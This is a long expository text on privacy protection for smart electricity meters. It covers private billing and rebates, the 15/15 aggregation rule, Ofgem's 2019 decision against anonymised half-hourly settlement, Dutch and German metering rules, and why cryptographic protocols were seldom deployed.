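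To get the extra money back, the customer keeps a hidden balance with the provider. Suppose the true bill is 90 and the customer adds 30:

1. The customer pays 120 and sends a commitment to the 30.
2. The customer proves in zero knowledge that the hidden balance, including the new 30, is not negative.
3. The provider combines the commitments to the prices with the commitment to the 30 and checks that the result fits a payment of 120.
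4. The provider multiplies the commitment to the 30 into its commitment to the balance. The balance is now 30, but the provider doesn't know that.

If the next bill is 70, the customer can pay 50 and reduce the balance from 30 to 10. Paying only 30 would make the balance negative, and the proof would fail. A customer who pays a deposit at the start can use negative noise starting with the first bill. With anonymous electronic cash, the customer could settle the bill without revealing any amount.

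Rebates eventually return most of the surcharge, but the customer can't safely recover all of it through visible payments. If the balance returned to zero, the payments would add up to the exact cost of everything used so far, and someone who knew all but one of the readings could work out the last one. Part of the balance therefore has to stay with the provider.

Backes and Meiser (2012), in *Differentially Private Smart Metering with Battery Recharging*, add noise to the home's electricity draw itself, whereas all the methods above add it to a record of what the customer used. A rechargeable battery in the home draws extra power at some times and supplies power at others, so the meter measures only the noisy load. This protects the household even if the utility controls the meter, but the household has to buy the battery.

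### Minimum group sizes

Regulators can also limit what a total reveals by setting a minimum group size instead of adding noise. California's 15/15 rule permits the release of a total if it covers at least 15 customers and none of them accounts for more than 15% of it. The first condition resembles what Asghar and colleagues describe as k-anonymity, which requires each customer to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others in the total. The second prevents one large consumer from dominating the total.

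For small groups, the rule and differential privacy lead to opposite results. Fifteen of the homes in the earlier example together use 3 kWh in an average half hour. If none of them used more than 0.45 kWh, the rule would permit releasing the exact total, but the Laplace mechanism at ε = 1 would add 7 kWh of noise and make the figure useless.

The rule is also hard to meet when one home uses a lot of electricity. A home that draws 5 kWh in a half hour stays within 15% of the group's total only if that total is at least 33.3 kWh, which takes about 140 other average homes. In a smaller group, the utility would have to withhold that half hour, and the gap would reveal that somebody's consumption was high. Monthly totals break the rule less often because short peaks average out.

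A minimum group size doesn't prevent someone from finding one home's reading by subtracting one total from another, because totals for 15 homes and for the same 15 plus a newcomer can both satisfy the rule. Even in a fixed group of 15, 14 neighbours who pool their readings can subtract them from the total to find the fifteenth. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a single home in both cases.

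However, the rule is much easier to apply. A utility can check both conditions in a spreadsheet and release exact figures. With differential privacy, someone has to choose ε, estimate the largest possible contribution and track every release. Once the privacy budget runs out, the utility must either stop publishing or accept a weaker guarantee. A grid operator that needs a new total every half hour uses up the budget quickly.

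## Great Britain's rejection of anonymised settlement

Masks, encryption and noise hide readings mathematically. A regulator can also try to protect readings by changing which organisation handles them. Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, considered such arrangements for half-hourly settlement and ruled them out on 25 June 2019. It published a consultants' report, a risk assessment and a summary of the responses it received, so its reasoning can be followed in some detail.

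### Load profiles and the opt-in rule

Settlement in Great Britain needs a consumption figure for every half hour. Older meters don't record consumption by the half hour, so the settlement system has traditionally estimated it. The system spreads the consumption shown by occasional meter readings over time using a load profile, the average pattern of a sample of similar customers.

Suppose the profile puts 40% of consumption in the evening, when electricity costs 30p per kWh, and the rest at times when it costs 10p. Two households each use 10 kWh a day, but one uses 1 kWh in the evening and the other uses 7 kWh. Under the profile, each household costs its supplier 4 × 30p + 6 × 10p, or £1.80. With half-hourly readings, the first costs £1.20 and the second £2.40. A supplier that persuades customers to run their washing machines at night therefore saves money only when settlement uses the half-hourly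 readings.

That incentive was the purpose of the reform. Ofgem's *Access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement purposes* (2019), a data protection impact assessment, cites estimated savings of £17 billion to £40 billion by 2050 from a more flexible energy system. Half-hourly settlement would help produce these savings but wouldn't be enough alone.

The data access rules stood in the way. Burns, Hills and Golding (2018), in *Access to data arrangements*, a report by the consultancy Baringa for Ofgem, summarise what a supplier could collect from a household:

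| Detail of the readings | What the supplier needed |
|---|---|
| Monthly or coarser | No consent, for billing and a few regulated duties |
| Daily | Notice to the customer and a chance to opt out; marketing excluded |
| Finer than daily | The customer's explicit consent |

Households therefore had to opt in to half-hourly settlement, while very small businesses ("microbusinesses" in the rules) were included by default but could opt out. Some suppliers that asked for half-hourly data got consent from as many as 80% of their customers, but rates varied widely, and Ofgem doubted that early adopters of smart meters were typical. It expected that a potentially significant share of households would stay on estimated profiles if the opt-in rule remained.

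The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, responded to a 2015 consultation by recommending that Ofgem fully explore anonymising or aggregating the readings. It said Ofgem should loosen the access rules only after ruling out more privacy-friendly alternatives. Ofgem hired Baringa to assess those alternatives.

### Three ways to hide the customer

The most protective option was for the meter to send half-hourly readings without any identifier, so that nobody would handle personal data. Burns and colleagues dropped it after objections from the Data Communications Company (DCC), which ran the network between smart meters and the energy industry, and from BEIS, the government department then responsible for energy. The DCC said that the system was designed so that "only genuine commands can be sent", and that it would immediately discard data without identifiers,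 which were part of the system's security. Burns and colleagues call the option infeasible in their report, although they acknowledge in a footnote that it was technically feasible but could have compromised security.

This objection doesn't apply to masking. The rejected option would have removed the meter's identity and left the reading visible, whereas masking hides only the reading, so the message can still include the meter's identity and a signature.

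The second option was a central anonymising body for customers who opted out of ordinary processing:

1. The customer tells the supplier, which notifies the organisation that keeps the register of meters.
2. The central body takes over the customer's meter from the supplier's agent and requests the readings through the DCC.
3. It checks the readings, estimates any that are missing and adds them up for each supplier.
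4. It submits the totals to settlement and sends each supplier regional totals for forecasting.

The supplier sees no half-hourly readings from these customers, but the central body sees them all, with identifiers attached. The protection depends on that body having no commercial reason to misuse the readings. Burns and colleagues didn't propose this for every household, because it would have centralised all settlement and ended competition between the companies that process meter data. They also said that if Ofgem centralised settlement anyway, a separate anonymising body would add little.

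The third option was a pseudonym service. It would collect the readings, replace each meter's number with a new identifier and pass the readings on to the usual companies for checking and adding up. Only the service and the meter registry would hold the list linking meter numbers to the new identifiers. Baringa paired this option with compulsory half-hourly settlement, so that settlement would use every smart meter's half-hourly readings but most companies wouldn't know whose readings they had. Baringa rejected using pseudonyms for households that had opted out, because pseudonymised readings are still personal data and customers might feel misled.

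Pseudonyms can fail even if nobody steals the list. A company processing a reading also needs the meter's region, supplier and other registration details. A supplier could match those details, or the date a customer joined, with its own records. A new identifier also leaves the load curve unchanged, and the curve alone can be enough to recognise a household. Burns and colleagues suggested giving suppliers only totals and releasing individual readings only in exceptional cases or never. They also listed a variant that would scramble the half hours within each day, but left such details for later design work.

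### Missing readings and disputed totals

The DCC's objection concerned one network's security rules. A more general difficulty is that settlement involves checking the meter readings and estimating some of them before adding them up. Existing procedures check that every expected meter has reported, that no reading exceeds the maximum possible for that connection, and that the data isn't corrupt. If a reading is missing or invalid, the processor estimates it, using the same customer's past consumption if possible.

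Suppose again that houses A, B and C have readings of 3, 5 and 2. If a fault makes B's meter report 500, someone who sees the individual readings can replace the 500 with the previous week's 5, but someone who sees only the total of 505 can't tell which meter to correct, only that something is wrong. Burns and colleagues considered letting the anonymising body check only that every meter had reported, but rejected this because they thought the harm from poorer data would outweigh the small gain in privacy. Anonymisation therefore had to come after collection, checking and estimation, so the body would hold identifiable readings for some time.

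Cryptography could do some of these checks on hidden readings. The range proofs used for threshold tariffs could also show that a committed reading is below the connection's maximum. Identifiers on the messages would show which meters had reported. Estimating a missing reading is harder because someone needs the customer's history. With the simplest masks, one missing message also makes the whole total unusable. A settlement system could estimate the missing reading from the household's daily reading and a load profile, but only if the protocol tolerates missing messages.

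Suppliers also wanted to be able to challenge the figures. They can face heavy settlement charges for a half hour in which they bought too little power, and Burns and colleagues expected them to resist a bill based on totals they couldn't examine. Some might have added a risk premium to their tariffs. Under the existing system, a supplier could compare, meter by meter, the electricity it was charged for in settlement with the amount it had billed to customers.

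The consultants proposed a limited period for queries. It had to be short enough for the body to delete the readings soon, but long enough for the supplier to obtain a 30-day meter reading for comparison. Early deletion was difficult because settlement ran for 14 months, or 28 with disputes. The reform was expected to shorten the normal timetable to four months, but Ofgem still thought individual half-hourly readings would probably have to be kept for at least 12 months in case of a dispute.

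A supplier could make part of this comparison without seeing the half-hourly readings. If it held a household's signed commitments, it could multiply a month of them together and check the result against the monthly reading it already had for billing. The household's device or meter would have to supply the combined opening. This check would confirm the monthly total, but it wouldn't resolve a dispute over a single expensive half hour. Neither Baringa's report nor Ofgem's decision discusses it.

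Baringa concluded that the choice was "finely balanced". It expected neither surviving option to reduce settlement accuracy much, since both kept the existing checks. The central body would be harder to justify if few customers opted out, because its fixed costs would be spent protecting few people.

### The responses and the decision

Ofgem opened its consultation on 10 July 2018 and received 32 responses from suppliers, network operators, consumer groups, metering companies and others. Ofgem's *Consultation on access to half-hourly electricity data for settlement purposes*, the decision document, reports that no respondent favoured the anonymisation option. Many didn't address it or simply opposed it. A few warned that errors would be impossible to trace once the data was anonymous.

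Most respondents also opposed the pseudonym service, which Ofgem called "hidden identity". They thought it would cost too much to address privacy concerns they considered modest, and that it would confuse customers. Some feared that collecting everyone's readings in one place would create a single point of failure.

Supporters of pseudonyms had a coherent case that hiding customers' identities would let Ofgem require the use of every smart meter's data in settlement while answering some of their concerns. One large supplier called the service straightforward and cost-effective, and wanted it for all consumption and export data, from businesses as well as homes. Another asked for research into whether it would increase trust, followed by a cost-benefit analysis. Several respondents wanted it for microbusinesses, which would lose their right to opt out.

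Ofgem ruled out both options because it believed their cost and complexity would outweigh the benefits. It acknowledged that it had only "qualitative" information about the costs. The one figure it reported came from a large supplier, which estimated the extra cost of either option at about 0.5% to 1% of the supplier's total cost for the reform. That estimate left out any charges from centralising parts of the system, so the full cost could have been higher. Even so, the estimate gives little support to the claim that the cost was prohibitive.

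Ofgem's own risk ratings don't explain the rejection either. For each option it rated the severity and likelihood of three risks on five-point scales and multiplied the two. It published the results in words, which correspond to these scores, with lower numbers being better:

| Option | Outsiders obtain or alter data | Companies misuse data | Reform's benefits are lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt in | 6 | 6 | 16 |
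| Opt out | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Compulsory | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Central anonymising body | 6 | 6 | 9 to 12 |
| Pseudonym service | 3 | 6 | 6 to 8 |

The pseudonym service has the best score, or shares it, in every column. But the scale is coarse and the ratings are judgments, and Ofgem noted that the service's score in the last column came with a potential for significant cost and delay. The table does show why an opt-out looked attractive, since it scored as well against misuse as either privacy option and required no new organisation. Ofgem had reasoned that a compulsory scheme would make misuse more harmful, because it would include the households most reluctant to share their readings.

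There was also little evidence for the fear of confusing customers. Baringa had assumed that stronger privacy wouldn't change how many people took part, and noted that Ofgem planned focus groups to test this. But Ofgem left both privacy options out of its 2018 Consumer Panel discussions because it considered them too complex for participants. In a separate survey of about 1,467 people, 65% were willing to share half-hourly data for settlement, 19% were neutral and 16% were unwilling. Slightly fewer respondents trusted a central processing body (53%) than trusted their own supplier (58%), which weakened the case for the anonymising body.

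The timing also mattered, because Ofgem told the industry group designing the new system to proceed without either option in November 2018, seven months before the final decision. By February 2019 the group preferred a design in which every supplier's agents would send individual readings to central systems run by Elexon, the company that administers settlement. Elexon had previously received totals. The reform would thus create a central store of detailed readings, although respondents had cited the danger of such a store as an argument against pseudonyms. Ofgem said it would assess security before approving the design.

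### What households could refuse

Ofgem rejected the privacy options and instead required suppliers to process households' half-hourly readings for settlement unless the customer opts out. The legal basis for the processing is this obligation rather than the customer's consent, because European data protection law doesn't count silence as consent. A household that opts out still provides daily readings, and the settlement system uses a load profile to spread each day's consumption over the half hours.

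About half of the respondents wanted no opt-out. One supplier reported that 18% of its customers already refused to share daily data, and another believed that refusals of 10% to 20% would seriously distort settlement. Households with high evening consumption might have the most reason to refuse, or their suppliers might encourage them to. Ofgem replied that it had no evidence that a compulsory scheme was necessary, and promised to review the rule once it knew how many people opted out and why.

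Microbusinesses could no longer opt out of sharing half-hourly data for settlement, and households couldn't opt out of sharing it for electricity they exported, for instance from solar panels. Households that already had a smart meter stayed under the opt-in rule until they changed their contract.

Ofgem also dropped its consultation proposal to give suppliers half-hourly totals by region and meter type for forecasting. Many suppliers objected that they needed to group customers in new ways as electric cars, batteries and heat pumps spread. Ofgem agreed and let them use the individual readings collected for settlement. The same objection would apply to a masking protocol with fixed groups, since a total for one region can't later be divided into homes with and without an electric car.

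Neither the Baringa report nor Ofgem's decision assesses masks, homomorphic encryption, secret sharing or billing proofs. The five options in the consultation were organisational, and each gave some body access to readings it could identify. Some respondents said there were no other options. Ofgem therefore did not rule on the protocols that cryptographers had published several years earlier, but its decision shows that they would have had to meet demands such as flexible grouping and a way to correct single readings.

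### Network operators' privacy plans

Ofgem treated network operators, the companies that run the local cables, differently. They may use household readings more detailed than monthly totals if Ofgem approves their procedures for masking the identity of the customer or premises. They usually mask it by aggregating readings. At the time of the consultation, Ofgem had recently approved a privacy plan from the operator Western Power Distribution.

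One respondent asked why suppliers couldn't work under the same system as network operators. Ofgem replied that network operators needed only totals and had less opportunity to use the readings for marketing or pricing, because they have no direct commercial relationship with households. Ofgem also thought it would be impractical to review a plan from every supplier. A supplier that wanted to avoid half-hourly settlement could have deliberately submitted an inadequate plan.

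Such a plan relies on the operator following approved procedures and doesn't need new cryptography in the meter. Network operators now publish, as open data, half-hourly totals for groups of homes on the same low-voltage cable.

### The reform by late 2026

Ofgem approved market-wide half-hourly settlement in April 2021. The industry began moving meters to the new arrangements in October 2025 and planned to finish in 2027, so both the old and new systems were still running in late 2026. The evidence Ofgem wanted for its review of the opt-out depends on this move, because few households had been settled on half-hourly readings before it.

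The institutions that hold and carry the data are changing too. In *Smart Data Repository*, Ofgem seeks views on changes to licences and industry codes that would allow a repository to be set up and run. According to Sözcü's *Elektrik sayaçlarında büyük değişikliğe gittiler*, the non-profit company DCC2 took over the smart meter network from Smart DCC on 2 November 2026. The network connects more than 39 million meters in about 23 million homes and small businesses. About 30% of households still had no smart meter, so their settlement continues to depend on estimates.

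## Access rules in the Netherlands and the gateway in Germany

The Netherlands and Germany both changed their metering systems to protect privacy without relying on masks or proofs. Dutch law limits who may read a meter and how often. Germany places a certified device between the meter and anyone who wants its readings.

### The bills the Dutch Senate refused

In 2008 the Dutch parliament debated two bills that would have put a smart meter in every home. The meters would have sent quarter-hourly electricity readings and hourly gas readings to the grid operators, which would have passed them on to suppliers. Anyone who refused a meter would have risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison.

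The Dutch Data Protection Authority objected that the bills gave no valid legal basis, such as consent, for this processing and did not make clear who could see which readings. The Minister of Economic Affairs then required the customer's explicit consent for passing quarter-hourly or hourly readings to suppliers, who would still get daily readings without consent. The authority considered the new version lawful, and the lower house passed both bills in July 2008.

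The Dutch consumers' association had doubts about the smart meter bills and commissioned a legal study. *Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’* (Cuijpers and Koops, 2008) tested the bills against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, family life and the home. A government may interfere with these only if the interference has a basis in law, serves one of the aims listed in the article, such as the country's economic well-being, and is "necessary in a democratic society". Necessity is the hardest condition to meet. The government must show a pressing social need, that no less intrusive measure would do, and that the benefits are in proportion to the harm.

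The two lawyers later recounted the affair. According to Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, their study found that the government had not shown any of these to be necessary:

- sending quarter-hourly or hourly readings to grid operators;
- sending daily readings to grid operators and suppliers;
- forcing every household to accept a smart meter.

They objected mainly to the lack of evidence. The bills were supposed to save energy by showing customers how much they used, but a display in the home could do that without sending readings outside the house. The government also wanted to be able to cut off customers remotely, partly to deal with fraud, but had produced little evidence of how common fraud was.

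Later figures support the doubts about energy savings. *Smart metering in the Netherlands*, a 2019 review by Van Aubel and Poll, reports that the official cost-benefit analysis assumed electricity savings of 3.2%, while measured savings averaged about 1%. Most customers saw only a yearly bill or a summary every two months. The supplier Eneco reported savings of 3.2% on electricity and 6.1% on gas among users of its in-home display, though it had an interest in a good result.

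The Dutch Senate can accept or reject a bill but cannot amend it. Senators noticed that the Data Protection Authority had checked the bills only against the national data protection act and not against Article 8. The compulsory rollout and the threat of prison for anyone who refused a meter alarmed them most. On 7 April 2009 the Senate declined to accept the bills unless the government changed them, which it did through two repair bills in 2010. Hoenkamp and Huitema (2012) write in *Good standards for smart meters* that preparations began in 2005 and that privacy concerns delayed the rollout until 2011.

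The test requires considering less intrusive alternatives, and Cuijpers and Koops list adding up meter data within the grid among those the drafters neglected. But the protocols for private billing and aggregation date from 2010 onwards, so the senators had no worked-out cryptographic design to ask for in 2009. European law does not prescribe such a design either. In *Responsible And Safe Home Metering*, Polčák concludes that the billing protocol by Rial and colleagues would meet data protection requirements, but that other architectures would too.

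### What replaced compulsion

The repair bills removed the penalties and gave customers a right to refuse. The Senate accepted the amended legislation in February 2011. It left households with four choices:

| Choice | Readings that leave the home |
|---|---|
| No smart meter | Usually one a year, which the customer reports |
| Smart meter "administratively off" | No remote consumption readings, apart from brief technical checks |
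| Smart meter, standard regime | One a year, one every two months, and one when the customer moves or switches supplier, plus what the grid operator needs for its legal duties |
| Smart meter, with consent | Daily or quarter-hourly readings |

A meter that is administratively off still works and is still connected to the grid operator. The operator can update its software and, after installing the meter, may read everything for up to ten days to check that it works. The customer's protection therefore depends on the operator following the rules.

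In 2017 about 10% of consumers refused a smart meter and 2% had theirs turned off, according to Van Aubel and Poll. One refusal in five followed negative press reports about the meters' accuracy, so privacy was not the only reason. Cuijpers and Koops had worried that if too few people accepted, the European target of 80% coverage could become a reason to pressure the rest. By late 2025 more than 90% of small connections had a remotely readable meter, so the target no longer gave a reason for such pressure.

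Refusals could still increase. In surveys about network tariffs that vary by time of day, CE Delft (2026) found that at most 15% of consumers said they would consider switching off their meter's data transmission. Such answers are a poor forecast of what people will do, but even a modest number of missing meters weakens some uses of the data. For example, Van Aubel and Poll point out that detecting stolen electricity by comparing household totals with a measurement on the cable requires almost every home to take part.

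### Where the readings stay

The Dutch design gives customers much finer readings than it gives anyone else. Each connection, or port, has its own purpose:

| Port | Who uses it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | The customer's own equipment | A reading every 10 seconds, which the meter does not store |
| P2 | Other meters in the home | Hourly gas readings, sent to the electricity meter |
| P3 | The grid operator | Stored readings: quarter-hourly for 10 days, daily for 40 days, monthly for 13 months |
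| P4 | Suppliers and companies that offer energy apps or advice | The readings from P3, on request |

P4 is a web service and not a socket on the meter. In the system that Van Aubel and Poll describe, a request for readings takes up to a day:

1. The supplier asks EDSN, a central organisation that the grid operators set up.
2. EDSN forwards the request to the customer's grid operator.
3. The operator reads the meter through P3 and sends the result to EDSN.
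4. The supplier returns the next day to collect it.

The operators deliberately avoided storing readings centrally. As a result, the monthly readings needed for the bill could be lost if a meter broke.

P1 resembles the link that private billing needs, because it delivers readings to a device that the customer controls. But P1 readings carry no proof of where they came from, and a customer could easily build a device that imitates the port. A household that computed its own bill could invent P1 readings and correctly calculate a bill from them. Van Aubel and Poll suggest checking P1 data against the quarter-hourly readings from P3. That would catch an invented total for a quarter of an hour, but it would require sending the operator the readings that private billing is meant to hide. Signing the P1 readings would avoid this disclosure, though the meters would need changing.

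The port also sends data in only one direction, so equipment in the home cannot attack the meter through it. The operators abandoned the remote off-switch when the large-scale rollout began, because someone who gained control of it could have disconnected homes, hospitals or police stations. They also disabled it in existing meters wherever a software update could do so.

The known leaks came from weak checks on who was asking for data:

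- In 2015 a journalist showed that some energy service companies did not check customers' identities at all. Anyone could claim to live at an address and ask for its readings.
- In 2016 an employee of a supplier requested a large volume of customer data from EDSN without a valid reason. It included names, addresses, current suppliers and the end dates of contracts.
- In 2017 a supplier's website showed the annual consumption of any address that a visitor typed in.

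The data in the 2016 and 2017 leaks came from EDSN's central register, which held a standardised yearly consumption figure for each connection but no monthly or quarter-hourly readings. Keeping the detailed readings in the meters had limited the damage. From 2018 companies had to supply the last three digits of the customer's bank account number, or the customer's year and month of birth, as evidence that the customer had given permission. This makes it harder to collect data in bulk, but it wouldn't stop someone who knows the customer. Van Aubel and Poll note that a company could instead have the meter display a code for the customer to report back, as companies in Britain do.

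### What Dutch grid operators may read in 2026

The new Dutch Energy Act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the energy regulator ACM's *Focus op energie 2026* (2026). Staatscourant's *Invoeringsregeling Energiewet* (2025), the ministerial regulation that introduces the act, makes grid operators rather than suppliers responsible for collecting and checking readings from meters that communicate, starting on 1 May 2026.

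Under the new rules, the operator collects quarter-hourly electricity readings when customers want to see them or share them with another company, or have chosen a contract that charges by the quarter-hour. It must also collect readings promptly if its own legal duties require them. For ordinary bills, it gives the supplier midnight readings.

The regulation also requires operators to keep a register of the readings they collect. They keep quarter-hourly electricity readings for ten working days, or for two years if the customer asks, and most other readings for two years. This weakens the earlier protection against leaks, since detailed readings now also exist outside the meter. However, the register covers only what the operator has collected, so it doesn't include every home's load curve.

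Customers can still refuse a communicating meter, but they can no longer keep an old rotating-disc meter indefinitely. According to an explanatory note in the official gazette (Staatscourant, 2025), every small connection must have a smart or digital meter from 1 January 2026. Customers who refuse the smart meter get a digital one that doesn't communicate.

Much of the protection is procedural. The act creates a data exchange body, which TNO (2025) describes as a gatekeeper that identifies users, checks what they may see and logs their access. Some of the detailed rules were still in draft in the summer of 2026, when the government consulted on the *Regeling gegevensuitwisseling Energiewet* (2026).

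The grid operators also publish a list of purposes for which they may use smart meter data. Netbeheer Nederland's *Goedgekeurde use cases* (2025), which their association updated in February 2026, contains 16 of them, including these:

| Purpose | Limit |
|---|---|
| Finding voltage problems | A count of incidents every quarter of a year; if there are unusually many, ten-minute voltage averages and solar feed-in for up to 10 days |
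| Finding unregistered solar panels | Energy fed into the grid over one week, up to four times a year |
| Predicting the load on local cables | Only sums of quarter-hourly readings, over enough connections to prevent identification |
| Counting private charging points for cars | Only readings already collected for another purpose, with results combined by area |
| Finding home batteries | Up to 20 days a year, and no meters that are off or read monthly |

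In 2019 Van Aubel and Poll found that operators did not seem to use individual households' consumption data. The growth of electric cars and batteries has since given them reasons to use it.

Masked aggregation was designed for tasks much like predicting the load on a cable, but here the operator receives the individual readings and adds them up itself. The readings come from customers who already share quarter-hourly data with a supplier or an app, and the operator uses standard profiles for everyone else. Masking these customers' readings would achieve little, because the operator has to deliver them unmasked to the supplier or app. Masks would be more useful for the other households, which could contribute their actual consumption to the total without revealing their own readings. The operator could then rely less on profiles.

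Masks would not help to count charging points, because the operator has to recognise a charging session in each home's load curve before it can combine the results. A neighbourhood total doesn't show how many cars were charging. Counting charging points without seeing the curves would take a more powerful technique, such as the secret sharing that Danezis, Fournet and colleagues used for comparisons.

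The operators' list requires the group behind a total to be large enough, but sets no minimum number of connections. If the group is too small, the operator should combine a larger area. American regulators are more specific; Polčák mentions a New York rule that requires at least four households, each with less than half of the total. A fixed number is easier to check, although four is very few.

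One case on the list relies on removing identifiers. For a University of Twente study of dynamic prices, the grid operator Liander removes the connection codes before handing over quarter-hourly readings. It also requires at least ten customers with dynamic contracts and ten without in each postcode area. The load curves stay unchanged, so this approach has the same weakness as the pseudonyms Ofgem considered.

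### A certified gateway in place of a proof

Germany chose to filter the data with a smart meter gateway, which the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) specifies in technical guideline TR-03109. The gateway receives readings from one or more meters, stores them and can apply a tariff locally. A configured profile determines which results the gateway sends, to whom and when.

In the earlier billing example, the readings were 3, 1 and 4 units at prices of 10, 20 and 10. The gateway can add up the readings at each price and send the supplier only the totals, 7 units at the low price and 1 unit at the high price. The supplier then charges 7 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 90 without learning how the 7 units were divided between the two low-price periods.

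A zero-knowledge bill also keeps the readings in the home, but gives the supplier a different reason to believe the result:

| | Gateway | Zero-knowledge bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who computes | A certified device | Any device the customer chooses |
| What the supplier receives | 7 and 1 | 90, with signed commitments and the data to check them |
| Why the supplier accepts it | The device has passed a security evaluation | The commitments match the bill |
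| If the software makes a mistake | The wrong total may look normal | The check fails |

The zero-knowledge bill and the gateway both need a trustworthy meter, since neither can detect a false reading at the source. The zero-knowledge bill reveals a little less, because the supplier sees only the amount owed and not the consumption at each price. The gateway has the advantage of producing an ordinary number that existing billing software can use.

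The gateway also keeps tariffs out of the meter, so a new price requires a new profile rather than a new meter program. Danezis and colleagues had warned that a meter that computes bills would be expensive to certify. In Germany, the gateway needs that certification instead, and its security requirements follow Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating product security. Van Aubel and Poll call such evaluations "notoriously time-consuming and expensive" and think they may discourage manufacturers from entering the market.

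Dynamic tariffs remove much of the benefit of local totals. If the price changes every quarter of an hour, a day has 96 prices, and a separate total for each price is just the list of readings. The gateway could avoid this by multiplying each reading by its price and sending only the sum. But the BSI guideline also allows the gateway to send out the quarter-hourly readings for the supplier to price. German suppliers generally bill dynamic tariffs this way, so these customers' detailed readings leave the home.

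The mathematics of private billing doesn't require this. The fast version of the protocol by Danezis and colleagues can handle 96 public prices a day as easily as two. A supplier might still want the readings for settlement or forecasting, and a private bill does not provide them.

### Why masks and the gateway conflict

A gateway can limit what data leaves one building, but it can't compute a neighbourhood total alone, because it has no data from the other buildings. Each home has to send out some data for the total, and a masked reading would reveal less than a plain one. Gateways and masking could in principle complement each other, but Defend and Kursawe found them hard to combine.

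Suppose house A's meter masks its reading before the gateway receives it. In the earlier example the reading is 3 and the mask is 57, so the gateway receives 60. It can't bill the customer for 60 units, and it can't determine whether the message contains a reading of 3, a different reading or some other data. If it forwards the message anyway, it no longer controls what leaves the home.

The meter could send the gateway the plain reading, 3, along with the masked one, 60. The gateway could then compute the bill, but it would need the mask to check that 60 is the masked form of 3. If the gateway has the mask, it can add the mask to the reading itself, so the meter doesn't need to.

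The masking therefore belongs inside the gateway, which already holds the plain reading. But a gateway may serve several meters, such as those in a block of flats, and would need to manage masks for each. Its manufacturer would also have to get the masking software through the same demanding certification as the rest of the device. Defend and Kursawe concluded that masking would be complex inside the gateway and would not work in any meaningful way outside it.

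## Why few of these protocols were deployed

A protocol counts as deployed here if it runs in paying customers' meters as part of a utility's ordinary work. This excludes simulations, prototypes and the 100 meters in the Dutch laboratory. The German gateway comes closest, because it serves paying customers and can keep their readings at home, but the supplier relies on the device's certification instead of a proof. British network operators publish totals for groups of homes, but they add up the readings after collecting them.

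Jawurek and two colleagues wrote in 2012 that legal and voluntary rules were the only protection in use. All three had designed such protocols and would have had good reason to mention a deployment, but most of the protocols were then only a year or two old. In 2016 Danezis still listed the Dutch work as a pilot. The evidence for later years is thinner. A national deployment would be hard to miss, because meters from several manufacturers need a common specification, and such specifications are usually public. But a utility that used masks on a few thousand meters from one manufacturer could have gone unreported, especially outside the English-speaking world. The evidence therefore suggests that few of these protocols, and perhaps none, were deployed.

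### Computing cost

Researchers often blame the meter's small processor. *A Secure and Privacy-preserving Protocol for Smart Metering Operational Data Collection* (2018) states that homomorphic encryption requires a lot of computation on smart meters. *A Comprehensive Review on Privacy-Preserving Metering in Smart Grid* (2018) calls the complexity this encryption adds to the meter a major downside.

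Cryptography has been too slow for electricity equipment before. *Smart meter security*, a 2011 survey by Anderson and Fuloria, describes a proposed standard for signing messages between control devices in a substation. A signature took tens of milliseconds on ordinary hardware, but the messages had to arrive within four milliseconds. Equipment makers said they could not comply, and the working group began looking for another method.

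The Dutch meters needed about a tenth of a second to mask a reading in a group of 50. A meter has far more time than that, since it records a reading only every 15 or 30 minutes. Molina-Markham and others tested the commitment and masking protocols on low-cost microcontrollers and, according to Jawurek and colleagues, found the elliptic-curve versions practical even for very cheap devices. The proofs for threshold tariffs need more computation, but they run on the customer's computer. Danezis's slides in OWASP's *Engineering privacy-friendly computations* (2014) give a rate of 10 to 100 per second for the table look-ups behind these proofs. At that rate, a month of half-hourly readings takes between 14 seconds and two and a half minutes.

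The amount of computation required does rule out some designs, such as the one by Garcia and Jacobs for large groups, but it can't explain why nobody deployed the designs that need little. The mistaken belief that they all need too much may still have discouraged deployment. Dutch managers assumed that anything called homomorphic was impractical, and both 2018 papers repeated the complaint five years after the Dutch measurements.

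### Uses that need individual readings

Utilities had better grounds for objecting that they couldn't work with totals alone. In Great Britain, the companies that handle settlement replace faulty readings one meter at a time, and suppliers wanted to trace errors. In the Netherlands, Defend and Kursawe found that too many business processes relied on individual readings. Computing bills privately doesn't help with these tasks. The 2018 review likewise describes commitments as unsuitable for the detailed measurements used in grid operation.

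A single task that needs detailed readings can undo the benefit of protecting all the others. Suppose a company uses readings for five purposes, and masks or proofs would be enough for four of them. If the fifth requires every home's load curve, the company would still hold data it could misuse, even after paying for four protocols, unless it confined the fifth task to a few homes or a short period.

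How much suppliers needed individual customers' readings, rather than simply preferring to have them, is disputed. In 2010 Anderson, Fuloria and Leverett, in *Data Privacy and Security for Smart Meters*, told Ofgem that half-hourly totals would be enough for settlement, and predicted that suppliers would ask for each customer's half-hourly consumption anyway. Suppliers later persuaded Ofgem to let them use individual readings for forecasting. But the 2010 submission doesn't discuss faulty or missing readings, which became a central difficulty when Ofgem's consultants examined the question.

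Dutch utilities manage without most load curves. For households on the standard regime, suppliers bill from a few readings a year and use average profiles to estimate usage between them, a practice that half-hourly settlement was meant to end. Some tasks need individual readings, but the need also depends on how precisely a regulator wants to charge suppliers and customers.

### Installed meters and slow standards

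Changing a meter after installation can be very expensive. Anderson and Fuloria recount how customers in Soweto discovered that their prepayment meters reset to maximum credit when the voltage fell. Customers threw chains over the power lines to cause the drop, and the utility had to replace 55,000 meters. Anderson and Fuloria estimated that replacing 100 million smart meters in Europe would cost perhaps $20 billion, or $200 each, and take five years. Even a software update uses about a year's worth of charge in a smart gas meter, which has to run for ten years on one small battery.

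Deployment is also slow because power companies own equipment that lasts for decades, avoid depending on a single vendor and test products for strict compliance with standards. Asghar and colleagues point to closed older systems, regulation and the large number of companies involved, which together make standardised solutions more necessary than in other areas of data security.

In Britain, timing also worked against deployment. Anderson and colleagues warned in 2010 that suppliers might install a few million meters before the government finished the security specifications. They asked whether officials would then force suppliers to replace meters that compromised privacy or weaken the requirements to fit the meters. The first private billing and aggregation protocols appeared that same year, so including them in the specifications would have meant adopting untested research.

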